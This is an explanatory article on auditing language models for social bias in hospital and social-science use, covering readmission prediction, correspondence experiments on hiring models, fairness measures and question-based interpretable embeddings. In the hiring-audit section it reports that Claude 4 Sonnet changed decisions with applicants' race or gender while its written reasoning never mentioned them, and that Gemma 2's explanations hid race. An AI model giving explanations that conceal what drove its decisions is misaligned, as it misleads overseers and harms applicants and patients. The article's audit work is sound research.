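# Auditing language models for social bias with interpretable text representations, in healthcare and social science

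## What these audits examine and why readable features help

A language model is a neural network that learns statistical patterns from very large collections of human writing, and it can absorb some of the prejudice in that writing. Hospitals, universities and researchers use language models to process texts about people, such as discharge notes, applications and survey answers. An audit for social bias tests whether a system treats or describes people differently by race, gender or some other group membership when nothing relevant to the task justifies the difference. This is difficult because a language model turns a text into a long list of numbers with no stated meaning. In an interpretable text representation, each number stands for a concept that a person can read and check, such as "the note mentions diabetes". An auditor can then see which concepts differ between groups and which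 ones affect a decision.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, describe the kind of system that needs auditing. Their model, NYUTron, ran inside the record system of NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, from January to April 2022. Each time a physician signed a discharge note, NYUTron used the note to estimate the probability that the patient would be back in hospital within 30 days. Of the 29,286 discharges during the trial, 3,271 ended in a return. NYUTron had flagged 2,692 of these, about 82%, but only about one in five of its flags was correct. Its AUC was 78.7%, which means that for a random pair of patients, one who returned and one who didn't, it gave the higher risk to the one who returned about 79% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. The trial did not affect patients' care, but Jiang and colleagues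 suggest that such a score could lead to a follow-up call for a low-risk patient or more caution about early discharge for a high-risk one.

They also found that performance varied with the patients' demographics, and they left the causes for later work. If the scores run too low for one group, the model may have learned a prejudice from the notes, or doctors may write less detailed notes about those patients. The patients may also go to a different hospital when they fall ill again, in which case NYU's records, the source of the "readmitted" label, would not show their return. Each of these problems needs a different fix, and we can't identify the cause from an AUC.

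### How an association gets from text into a model

Jiang and colleagues trained NYUTron in two steps. In the first, pretraining, they gave the network 7.25 million hospital notes (about 4.1 billion words), hid about 15% of the text at random, and adjusted the network's internal settings until it became good at filling the gaps. This step needs no human labels. In the second, fine-tuning, they adjusted the network further on about half a million discharge notes, each labeled with whether the patient had come back to the hospital. Most current chatbots are pretrained to predict the next word instead of a hidden one, but the difference doesn't matter here.

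A model learns to fill gaps in text by learning which words tend to appear together. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021), an older survey, gives an example. BERT, the early Google model whose design NYUTron follows, assigned a probability of 0.615 to "He" as the missing first word of a sentence ending "is a doctor". If male pronouns appear near "doctor" more often than female ones in the training text, "He" is the better guess, and training strengthens whatever produced it. Training can't distinguish patterns that reflect medicine from those that reflect prejudice.

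The network stores what it learns in vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. An embedding is the vector that a network computes for a word or a text. Texts that resemble each other in the network's training tend to get similar embeddings, so software can compare two documents by comparing their numbers. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) lists search, text classification and topic modelling among the applications. Anything built on the embeddings can therefore pick up associations that helped the network guess words. Researchers have looked for such associations for more than a decade. *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2023) surveys 273 papers from before 2024, nearly half of them on gender. The early papers mostly measured distances between single words, such as "engineer" and "female", which is the idea behind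 embedding association tests.

### Inherited bias and label bias

A model has inherited bias when it has learned an unwarranted association with a social group from its pretraining text. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, asked a small version of Google's Gemma 2 to write 500 short histories of a patient with cocaine abuse. Although the prompt didn't specify race, 88% of the histories featured a Black patient. The model produced this result without being fine-tuned on biased hospital decisions.

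It is hard to establish where a language model's bias comes from. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) compared a clinical language model with the hospital notes it was trained on. The word "refused" was about twice as frequent in notes on Black patients as in notes on white patients (15.38 against 7.75 per 10,000 words), a pattern one would expect the model to copy. Yet 21 of the model's 32 statistically significant associations ran against the pattern in the notes. Soetan concludes that the model generated most of the bias itself. That seems premature, because the model had learned from general text before it was trained on the notes, and the comparison covers only the notes.

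Label bias, by contrast, is systematic unfairness in the past human judgements that a model learns to predict. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied it with 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. They raised the admissions officers' scores for men and lowered those for women by a known amount, then trained models on the altered scores. When the models worked from embeddings, the share of women in the top-ranked fifth fell steeply as the advantage given to men grew. Because the bias is in the scores being predicted, even a language model with no stereotypes about women would pass it on if its embeddings reveal which applicants are women. In this study, a simple model could predict gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%.

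Isley and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any training target that differs from what one cares about. Their medical example is an algorithm that predicts health spending as a stand-in for need. White patients on average spend more than equally sick Black patients, so the algorithm underestimates Black patients' need for care.

### Three ways into a decision

A language model can answer directly from the text. NYUTron does this after fine-tuning, and a general chatbot can do it from written instructions alone. In one prompt from *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026), the model is given the role of a clinical assistant, warned that mortality is rare, and asked for a probability of death between 0.00 and 1.00. Instructions alone have not always worked well. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*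 (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models without task-specific training scored between 36.6% and 71.7% AUC on four of five hospital tasks, and fine-tuning helped. With either approach, the network goes straight from text to answer, so an auditor can change the text and see how the answer changes, or examine the network's internals.

A language model can also supply embeddings to a second model, which is usually much simpler. Isley and colleagues embedded each applicant's résumé, essays, letters and transcripts, kept 250 numbers for each kind of document, and fitted a regression that predicted the admissions score from the roughly 1,000 numbers. An auditor can see the regression's weight for each number but learns little from it, because the individual numbers have no clear meaning.

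The language model can instead score named features, which the second model then uses. In the same study, models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series rated every application on 396 features that admissions staff considered important, such as the strength of a recommender's endorsement or the grade in microeconomics. A text's value on one named concept is a concept score, and the model that assigns it is the scorer. The idea predates current language models. Boag, Kovaleva and colleagues (2021), in *Hard for humans, hard for machines*, predicted psychiatric readmission from topics that software had extracted from discharge summaries. Inherited bias can enter through the scorer, and label bias can enter through the weights that the second model learns.

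### What a named vector shows

*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to make a readable vector, by answering a fixed list of yes/no questions about the text and writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. In an invented example, four questions about a discharge note ask whether the admission was an emergency, whether the patient has diabetes, whether the note mentions drug use, and whether the patient lives alone. Notes A and B differ only in that B mentions drug use. A second model multiplies each answer by a weight and adds the results to get a risk.

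We can scramble the same information into a new vector of four numbers. The first is half the sum of all four answers. Each of the other three is half the sum after flipping the signs of two answers, a different pair each time. We then adjust the weights to match.

| | Named vector (emergency, diabetes, drug use, lives alone) | Unnamed vector |
|---|---|---|
| Note A | [1, 1, 0, 1] | [1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5] |
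| Note B | [1, 1, 1, 1] | [2, 0, 0, 0] |
| Weights | [0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0] | [0.3, 0.2, 0, −0.1] |
| Risk for A | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Risk for B | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both versions carry the same information and give the same risks. In the named version, only one entry changes, and its weight of 0.3 accounts for the whole increase from 0.3 to 0.6. In the unnamed version, all four numbers change by 0.5, and no single weight corresponds to drug use. The unnamed vector works like a small black-box embedding, which is a vector from a neural network whose individual numbers have no stated meaning. Someone who knew the scrambling rule could undo it here, but real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers and come with no such rule.

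The names don't show whether 0.3 is a fair weight. Drug use may well make a return to hospital more likely. But a doctor can argue about that, and anyone can check that note B mentions drugs.

### Inspecting a system, or deciding from readable inputs

Auditors and designers use readable representations in two different ways. An auditor can use one to inspect a model that still makes decisions in its own way. Ahsan and Wallace did this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long vector with few active entries. One entry for Gemma 2 responded to "African American" and also to cocaine use and incarceration. When they artificially increased its value, the model more often judged that a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and none of its written explanations mentioned race. This use can therefore expose inherited bias, including bias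 that the model's explanations leave out.

The same method can be used to audit past human decisions. If applications with equal concept scores received different ratings depending on the applicant's gender, something outside the listed concepts influenced the reviewers. This may be label bias or a legitimate consideration missing from the list, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

A designer can instead make the readable representation the input, so that the second model computes its decision only from concept scores. If no feature names or reveals the group, and the scorer gives the same scores whatever the applicant's apparent gender, gender itself cannot affect the decision. Lawyers call discrimination based directly on gender disparate treatment. Isley and colleagues checked for it by switching names, pronouns and similar cues in the applications, and found virtually no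 effect on predictions from their 396 features. An auditor can run the same check on the scorer alone to expose inherited bias in the scores.

Bias in the labels can carry over into the second model's weights. Isley and colleagues use public service as an example. If women do more of it and past reviewers marked women down, the second model may give public service too little weight, and qualified women would lose out even though no feature mentions gender. This is disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than others. Readable features let an auditor see the suspicious weight, but someone still has to decide how much public service should count. A regression with hundreds of overlapping features may also spread the weight across so many of them that the pattern is easy to miss.

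### Why medicine and social science want this

Hospitals have good reason to use physicians' and nurses' notes, which contain predictive information that the structured parts of a record don't fully capture, as *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) points out. But a clinician who gets a risk score needs to compare the reasons for the score with the patient's condition, and can't do that with a list of unnamed numbers.

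For now, most AI in medical practice handles documents. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians reported at least one AI application in their practice. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%). Other uses included writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), summarising charts (28%) and assisting with diagnosis (17%). An audit confined to risk scores would miss much of what these tools do. Although a chart summary makes no decision, one that emphasises a patient's drug use can shape the next doctor's first impression of that patient.

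Social scientists mostly use language models to sort and label text. Fang, Garcia-Bernardo and van Kesteren teach this technique as a replacement for slow hand-coding in *Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation in Social Science and Humanities*, and Lin and Zhang (2025) tested it on research about social movements in *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation*. Some social scientists also generate artificial survey answers, now that real respondents are hard to reach. INFORMS's *Using LLMs to Synthesize Survey Data* (2026) covers this practice. Embeddings are also used in the field, for example to track how stereotypes of gender and ethnicity changed over time.

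A researcher doing this work wants a measurement, which good prediction doesn't guarantee. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (Plisiecki, 2026) points out that modern embeddings mix meaning with word frequency, capitalisation and punctuation. A psychologist might find that embeddings of people's essays predict a personality trait and still not know whether the prediction depends on the essays' content or their punctuation. A concept score at least comes with a label for what it is supposed to measure, so a second person can read the same essay and disagree with the score. But if the scorer rates one group's writing as angrier than it is, that error enters the data, and the scorer's prejudice will be published as a fact about the group.

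## Deciding what the audit must prove

"This model is biased" can mean several things, and proving one may show nothing about the others. A complaint about a readmission model could concern the associations stored in the network, the scores it gives to real discharge notes, the text it learned from, or the care patients receive. It helps to split the complaint into six claims before choosing a test.

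| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents an association with a group | A word-association test, or a second model that can read the group from the network's internal activity | Whether the association affects any output |
| The output depends on that association | An intervention that changes the association inside the network and leaves the document alone | Whether the effect occurs in ordinary use |
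| Outputs differ between groups in realistic cases | The system's actual task, run on realistic documents in which only the signs of group membership change | Whether something relevant to the task justifies the difference |
| The difference is unwarranted | A stated standard of fairness, and facts about the task | Where the difference came from |
| It came from pretraining text | A comparison of models with different pretraining text, or of one model before and after later training | Whether anyone acts on the output |
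| People are harmed | Records of decisions and outcomes, compared with what would have happened without the system | Which remedy would work |

### From an association to a harm

An association inside a language model is easy to find, and on its own it is weak evidence of a problem. A model that didn't associate names with genders would make basic mistakes with pronouns. An association also may not affect the model's output. In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) found that the internal representations of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, exaggerated the biases in its training text, but the text it generated did not.

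To show that an output depends on an association, an audit has to change the association and see whether the output changes. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with four open models that screened résumés. They ran the models on short invented scenarios about people of different races and genders, and averaged the internal activity for each group. The difference between two averages gives a direction, roughly "more Black" to "more white". While a model processed a résumé, they moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. Gaps in interview rates that had reached 11 percentage points fell below 2.5. The résumés stayed the same, so the change must come from what they altered inside the network. They may have altered more than race and gender, since one model also lost 3.7 points on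 a general knowledge test.

Interventions like this can push a network into a state that no real document would produce, so an auditor can't infer the size of the gap in practice from a large effect. The auditor needs realistic cases to measure that.

An audit needs separate evidence to show where a bias originated, because an unfair output could come from pretraining or post-training. In post-training, the later stage, developers adjust a chatbot's answers with examples and ratings. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* takes a suitable approach to tracing a bias to pretraining. The 2025 study uses a regression to test whether CLIP models, which link images with text, show stronger associations when pretrained on certain datasets. An outside auditor can rarely do the same for a commercial chatbot, because its developer doesn't release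 versions trained on different text.

Gupta and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group unfavourably, as a chart summary might. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly. To prove allocational harm, an auditor must know what staff did with the output. During NYUTron's trial, nobody acted on the scores, so even a badly biased one would not have deprived a patient of a follow-up call. Label bias can also harm people even when there is no inherited bias.

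### The correspondence experiment

The usual test for a gap in realistic cases is the correspondence experiment, which changes only the signs of group membership in a case and compares the decisions. Economists developed it to study human employers. In a well-known example, researchers answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and applicants with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is modeled on that experiment.

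Isley and colleagues define the bias that such an experiment measures as

bias_T(h) = E[h(T(X,m)) − h(T(X,f))]

Here X is a case, such as a discharge note or a job application, and h is the audited model, which gives each case a score. The procedure T rewrites a case to present the person as male, T(X,m), or as female, T(X,f). E is the average over all cases, so a positive result means that the male versions score higher on average. The same formula works for any other pair of groups, such as two racial groups.

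Suppose a hospital phones every discharged patient whose predicted risk of returning is at least 0.50, and an auditor rewrites four notes.

| Discharge note | Male version | Female version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Heart failure | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| 2. Pneumonia | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 3. Hip fracture | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 4. Asthma | 0.28 | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

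So bias_T(h) is 0.05. The hip fracture note has the largest difference, but neither version reaches the cutoff. Only the pneumonia patient gets a call as a man but not as a woman. If h stands for the decision (1 for a call, 0 for no call) instead of the risk score, the bias is 0.25. An auditor has to specify whether the claim is about the score or the decision.

Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. If the female version of the asthma note had scored 0.54, bias_T(h) would be exactly zero, even though gender would have changed three of the four scores. The individual differences are therefore worth reporting too.

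The result also depends on T. If T changes only names, a system that deletes names before processing a case will get a perfect result, whatever it infers from the rest of the text. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, also points out that a name can mix ancestry or class with other cultural cues, so the effect of a "Black name" may partly be an effect of perceived class. In medicine, some notes cannot be plausibly rewritten for another group, such as a note about prostate surgery changed to describe a woman.

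### Correspondence audits of hiring models

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, applied the method to real applications for teaching jobs, which they got from a large Texas school district through a public records request. The audit used the 801 of 1,373 applicants who had both a résumé and a video interview, according to the first version of the study, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

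The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) and two genders. They replaced names, pronouns and titles, picked a college at random from three similar Texas universities, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. Each language model received the job description, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the district should hire the candidate. To check that the models recognized the intended identities, the researchers asked them to name each candidate's race and gender. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

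The models slightly favoured women and candidates who were not white. In the study's supplemental material, which covers 11 models, the gaps in hiring rates were a few percentage points and were largest when the district would hire only top-rated candidates. In further tests with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, or added an instruction to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines.

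Before rewriting any applications, Gaebler and colleagues had also compared how often GPT-3.5 would select the real applicants from each group. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants when selection required a rating of 5, white applicants did better when it required at least a 4, and the groups were nearly equal when it required at least a 3. These estimates were imprecise. A larger sample would have helped with that, but the real applicants would still have differed in their qualifications. The correspondence experiment avoids this problem by giving every application every identity.

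Gao and colleagues ran a larger but simpler test. For each of about 6,000 real job advertisements, they invented four pairs of candidates, with only the name differing within each pair, and asked 14 models for a one-word answer on whether to call each candidate. GPT-3.5 gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, choosing the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The net gap, which is bias_T for a yes/no decision, is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. A field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large US companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and seven favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, even after a correction for testing so many models.

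Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between model generations. I'm cautious about that interpretation because their panel has only one model from 2023.

Gaebler and colleagues also found that a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 favoured minority candidates for teaching jobs, so the version and the task may matter as much as the model generation.

Small changes to the task can change how much bias an audit finds. When Karvonen and Marks told models not to discriminate and gave them résumés with little context, the racial gap stayed under 2 points in all four open models. When they added a company's name, location and culture description from its public careers page, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. They suspected that the diversity language in the description was the cause, but the gap remained in the commercial models they retested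 without it. The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signals changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the gaps in their study come from post-training meant to correct bias, though they did not test this. If they are right, the bias did not come from pretraining text. A gap that favours a historically disadvantaged group is still unequal treatment of identical applications.

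A simple model could infer race and gender from embeddings of the applications almost as well as before after the researchers had deleted names, pronouns and other obvious signs, according to the supplemental material. A system could therefore pass a name-swapping test perfectly and still treat groups differently because of a dialect or a previous job. Auditors compare results for whole groups to catch this.

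### Demographic parity and equal error rates

Demographic parity requires a system to select the same share of each group. Equal error rates require false alarms among people who turn out not to have the outcome, and misses among people who do, to be equally common in each group. The two standards can conflict with each other and with the correspondence experiment.

In this invented example, a model estimates every patient's risk of readmission as either 60% or 10%, and the hospital flags those at 60%. The estimates are accurate in both groups because 60% of the flagged patients return, as do 10% of the others.

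| | Group A (100 patients) | Group B (100 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 20 |
| Returned to hospital | 40 | 20 |
| False alarms among those who did not return | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Misses among those who returned | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The model fails demographic parity by a wide margin, and its false positive and false negative rates each differ fourfold between the groups. Yet its flags are equally reliable in both groups, and if the model ignores group membership, a correspondence experiment will find no bias. Better engineering can reduce this conflict but can't remove it, because when an outcome is more common in one group, no imperfect predictor can have both equally reliable flags and equal rates of both errors.

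Whether the model is unfair depends on why the groups differ. If group A is sicker, parity would mean withholding help from patients who need it or calling patients who don't. If the hospital discharges group A too early, the flags are accurate and the injustice happened before the model ran. If the records leave out group B's returns to other hospitals, some of the labels are wrong and the table understates how many returns the model misses.

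Parity makes most sense when there is good reason to think the groups are equally qualified or equally in need. If the labels are trustworthy, error rates are a better guide to whether a system works for everyone. Neither parity nor error rates can replace the correspondence experiment for testing whether a sign of group membership changes the score.

### When group membership is medically relevant

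Patient groups often differ in ways that matter for care. Sickle cell disease in the United States mostly affects Black people, so a model that flagged equal shares of Black and white patients for its complications would either miss Black patients or raise false alarms about white ones. Likewise, in a correspondence experiment, changing a patient from male to female should raise the estimated risk of breast cancer, and the resulting gap is not evidence of prejudice.

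Race is harder to judge than sex because it is a social category. It correlates with ancestry, but also with income, neighbourhood and how doctors treat people. The best-known dispute is over estimates of kidney function, which laboratories calculate from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A 2009 formula widely used in the United States raised the estimate by about 16% if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher measured kidney function than other participants with the same creatinine level.

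Critics objected that the formula applied a crude average to a diverse group. A higher estimate also makes the kidneys look healthier, which can delay a referral to a specialist or a place on the transplant list. In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula that does not use race.

People who defend using race in clinical prediction argue that omitting it can hurt the patients the omission is meant to protect. The newer creatinine formula tends to underestimate kidney function in Black patients, which can lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a drug or withhold it. Diabetes is a stronger example for their case. Asian Americans tend to develop type 2 diabetes at a lower body weight than white Americans, so a risk model that ignores race will underestimate the risk for many of them, and they may miss a screening test that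 would have helped.

Both sides have a point, and whether a model should use race can depend on the prediction. The case for using race is weakest where doctors can measure the relevant fact directly, as they often can for kidneys with a second blood marker called cystatin C. It is stronger where no such measurement exists and the patient benefits from the more accurate estimate. But it needs evidence about disease. Measured rates of diabetes can justify predicting a higher diabetes risk, but nothing comparable justifies using an association with race to predict that a patient will become belligerent, as Gemma 2 did in Ahsan and Wallace's experiment.

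### What makes a bias measure trustworthy

A measure has construct validity if its score tracks the thing it is supposed to measure. Bias measures often lack it because nobody has specified what an unbiased result would look like. Bommasani and Liang therefore define social bias as the distance between the associations a researcher observes and reference associations the researcher must choose.

Suppose a collection of text links "scientist" with men in 70% of cases and with women in 30%. If the reference is an equal split, the bias is |0.7 − 0.5| + |0.3 − 0.5| = 0.4. If the reference is the actual workforce, and 70% of scientists are men, the bias is zero. Both calculations are correct. The first would suit someone worried about stereotypes in school materials, and the second would suit someone checking whether a text describes the workforce accurately.

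Researchers then have to test the measure itself, including its validity. A valid measure should give sensible results in obvious cases, such as detecting a female association for a profession that is overwhelmingly female and stereotyped that way. It should also predict external data. Bommasani and Liang's measure for word embeddings correlated strongly with employment trends, while some older measures had no correlation or a negative one. This correlation makes their measure useful for studying social history, but doesn't show that it can predict what a hiring model will do.

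Other tests check reliability. A result that changes when a researcher swaps one reasonable word list or prompt for another reflects the researcher's choices more than the model. Gaebler and colleagues ran this kind of check by rewording their prompts.

### Does bias inside a model predict biased decisions?

If biased associations in a model predicted bias in its uses, auditors could test the associations once instead of testing every use. The evidence for this link is mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that the link was weak or inconsistent in early work on word embeddings and in some later work on fine-tuned models, but stronger in studies of models adapted with a prompt.

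Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found one of the strongest links. They gave four models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and measured how much more often each model chose an occupation when the pronoun was male. They did this once using the model's raw word predictions and once using a prompt that turned the sentence into a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. Using the same metric for both tests removes a common reason for weak correlations, but it also makes the tests very similar. The result therefore shows that prompting leaves a stereotype in place, but gives much less evidence about whether the stereotype affects decisions about actual applicants.

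In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4's word associations predicted its decisions. They asked it to pair words with groups, such as "wedding" or "office" with Julia or Ben, and then to decide which of the two should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. They scored the pairings from −1 to 1, and each additional point multiplied the odds of a stereotypical decision by about 2.7. These scores predicted decisions better than embeddings did. However, both tasks were in the same prompt, so the pairings may have influenced the decisions. GPT-4 was also less biased when it judged one person at a time than when it had to choose between two.

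Abdullah X tested separately whether models associate surnames with social status and whether surnames affect their scoring of candidates, and found almost no connection between the two. The study used Chilean surnames, some of which signal membership of the elite. Eight models divided 100 points among levels of social status for each surname. Seven gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones, and in Gemini 3.6 Flash the difference was 62 points. The same models then scored 192 invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with identical evidence under different surnames. In five models, including Gemini, the effect of an elite surname was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Results for the other three were inconclusive or borderline.

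Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20. With so few models, that estimate is very uncertain. The candidates also came with clear evidence of merit, which may have left little room for a surname to affect the scores. But a model can have a very strong association and still give nearly equal scores, as Gemini did.

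## Describing texts by answers to written questions

A correspondence experiment can show that a risk score changes with a patient's apparent race or gender, but not which parts of a note raise or lower the score, or why two groups of real patients have different average scores. To investigate these questions, an auditor can turn each note into answers to a list of written questions, then fit a model to the answers that is simple enough for the auditor to see how each answer affects its output.

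Most current versions of this idea build on QA-Emb (question-answering embeddings), presented in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024). Benara, Singh and colleagues developed it to predict brain activity from the words a person hears, using recordings of three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in a brain scanner. The procedure would be much the same for discharge notes.

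### From questions to a fitted model

Benara and colleagues first used six prompts to have GPT-4 write candidate questions. The prompts included instructions to draw on knowledge of neuroscience, list properties of sentences in stories, and summarise examples from the data. GPT-4 produced 674 yes/no questions, such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?"

Two smaller open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, answered every question about each ten-word stretch of a story. The researchers counted yes as 1 and no as 0, then averaged the two models' answers to each question, which gave a list of 674 numbers for each stretch.

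Many of the questions overlapped or had little to do with brain activity. The researchers pruned them with the elastic net, a form of regression that penalises every weight and so pushes the weights of unhelpful questions to exactly zero. A heavier penalty leaves fewer questions, and one setting left 29.

They then fitted a linear model to the surviving questions with ridge regression, which chooses the weights θ that minimise

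Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ·v(xᵢ))² + λ‖θ‖²

Here v(xᵢ) is the list of answers for text xᵢ, and yᵢ is the outcome to predict. The product θ·v(xᵢ) is the weighted sum of the answers. The last term discourages large weights to keep the model from fitting noise, and λ sets its strength. In a hospital audit, yᵢ could be whether the patient came back, which would give a new prediction model. It could also be the score that an existing model gave the note, which would give a readable approximation of that model.

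The predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with the recordings. Brain recordings are noisy, and even the best embeddings from Llama models did only slightly better. An established readable method with 985 features did worse. For one listener, 29 questions were enough to beat that method, with a correlation of 0.122 against 0.118. Anyone can read 29 questions in a few minutes, so a useful readable model can be short.

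### Whether the answers are right

A readable vector is misleading if its answers are wrong. Benara and colleagues tested their scorers on 54 collections of texts with known yes/no answers. The scorers did fairly well on average, but on "Is the input about math research?" their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The texts for which the correct answer was no came from chemistry and other quantitative fields, and the scorers answered yes to most of them, probably because of the numbers and notation. A scorer could similarly answer yes to "Does the patient misuse drugs?" whenever a discharge note lists an opioid prescription.

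The texts in this test averaged more than 50 words, and some had over 1,000. They are therefore a better guide to how a scorer would handle a discharge note than the ten-word stretches in the brain study.

Good predictions don't guarantee good answers, as another result shows. Running a language model 674 times for every stretch of text is slow, so the researchers trained a smaller network to produce all the answers at once. Its answers matched Llama 3's 88.5% of the time, but the correlation with the brain recordings fell only slightly, from 0.114 to 0.111. Each prediction draws on many questions and many stretches of text, so individual errors mostly average out.

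Scoring errors may not average out in a bias audit. If the scorer wrongly reports drug use more often in one group's notes, averaging over thousands of notes doesn't remove that error. An auditor therefore has to check the answers' accuracy separately for each group.

### Questions that tell texts apart

Questions written from a general prompt tend to be generic. Nearly every document would get a yes to "Is the text informative?", so the answer gives little information about any of them. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* with a method called CQG-MBQA, where CQG stands for contrastive question generation.

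They computed a black-box embedding for each of 6.8 million texts and used the embeddings to group the texts into 5,000 clusters. For each cluster, they gave GPT-4o mini six texts from inside it, 18 from neighbouring clusters and 18 from elsewhere, and asked it to write ten questions whose answer was yes for all six texts from the cluster and no for all the others. The neighbouring texts force the questions to be specific. For example, "Does the animal use echolocation to navigate and hunt?" separates whales and dolphins from sharks and rays, while "Does it live in water?" does not.

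The researchers then tested each question on ten fresh texts, five from its own cluster and five from others, and computed

quality = (share of yes answers inside the cluster) − (share of yes answers outside it)

A question that gets a yes for four of the five texts inside a cluster and one of the five outside it has a quality of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Keeping up to four of the best questions per cluster and dropping near-duplicates left 9,614 questions.

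To see why two texts have similar vectors, a person would have to read the questions to which both texts get a yes. There were 449 of these per pair on average for CQG-MBQA, against 1,467 with questions generated in the style of QA-Emb. Similarity scores based on CQG-MBQA's questions also matched human judgements better. But 449 questions is still far too many to read for every pair of discharge notes.

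### Fewer questions to read

Oda and colleagues tackled that problem by arranging the questions in four levels, from general to specific. They split the same collection of texts into 40 large clusters, split each of those into five, and repeated this twice more. They used the CQG method to generate questions at every level. The table gives the size of each level and its scores on two standard tasks: matching human ratings of how similar two sentences are, and finding the right document for a search query. Higher scores are better.

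| Level | Clusters | Questions | Sentence similarity | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most general) | 40 | at most 400 | 66.9 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 200 | 861 | 74.3 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 27.3 |
| 4 (most specific) | 4,996 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 31.6 |
| CQG-MBQA, rebuilt for comparison | 5,000 | 16,419 | 79.3 | 30.9 |

Using more questions improves results but leaves more to read. Oda and colleagues consider the third level the best compromise, because the reading load rises sharply at the fourth while performance improves only slightly. That is true for sentence similarity, but for search the third level scores more than four points lower than the fourth.

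They also found a way to shorten the explanation without changing the detailed vector or its performance. Each specific question has a parent at the level above, which a separate model picks by estimating whether a yes to the specific question implies a yes to the general one. A person who wants to know why two texts are similar reads only the parents and has less to read, because many specific questions share a parent.

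An auditor should be careful when replacing specific questions with general ones. For most pairs of levels, the specific question implied its general counterpart in more than two thirds of cases, so a substantial number of replacements could still be wrong. Even a correct replacement loses detail. In one of the paper's examples, "Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions?" becomes "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" If a question about drug use became one about health in the same way, the summary would omit the concept the auditor most needs to see.

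### Readable names on a black-box embedding

The original QA-Emb has a language model read the text and answer each question. When CQG-MBQA and the hierarchical version process a new text, they instead compute a black-box embedding of it and predict the answers from that embedding by regression. The questions are readable, but the predicted answers come from a vector of 1,024 entries with no stated meaning.

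Having a language model answer every question about every text is expensive. Sun, Huang and colleagues estimated that answering 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million articles would cost about $245,000 with GPT-4o mini. Their alternative, MBQA, costs about $41. GPT-4o mini answers each question for only 1,000 sample texts, and a small network for each question learns to predict those answers from the texts' embeddings. Oda and colleagues used the same design with 100 sample texts per question. Each of their networks reduces an embedding's 1,024 numbers to eight and then to one, the probability of a yes.

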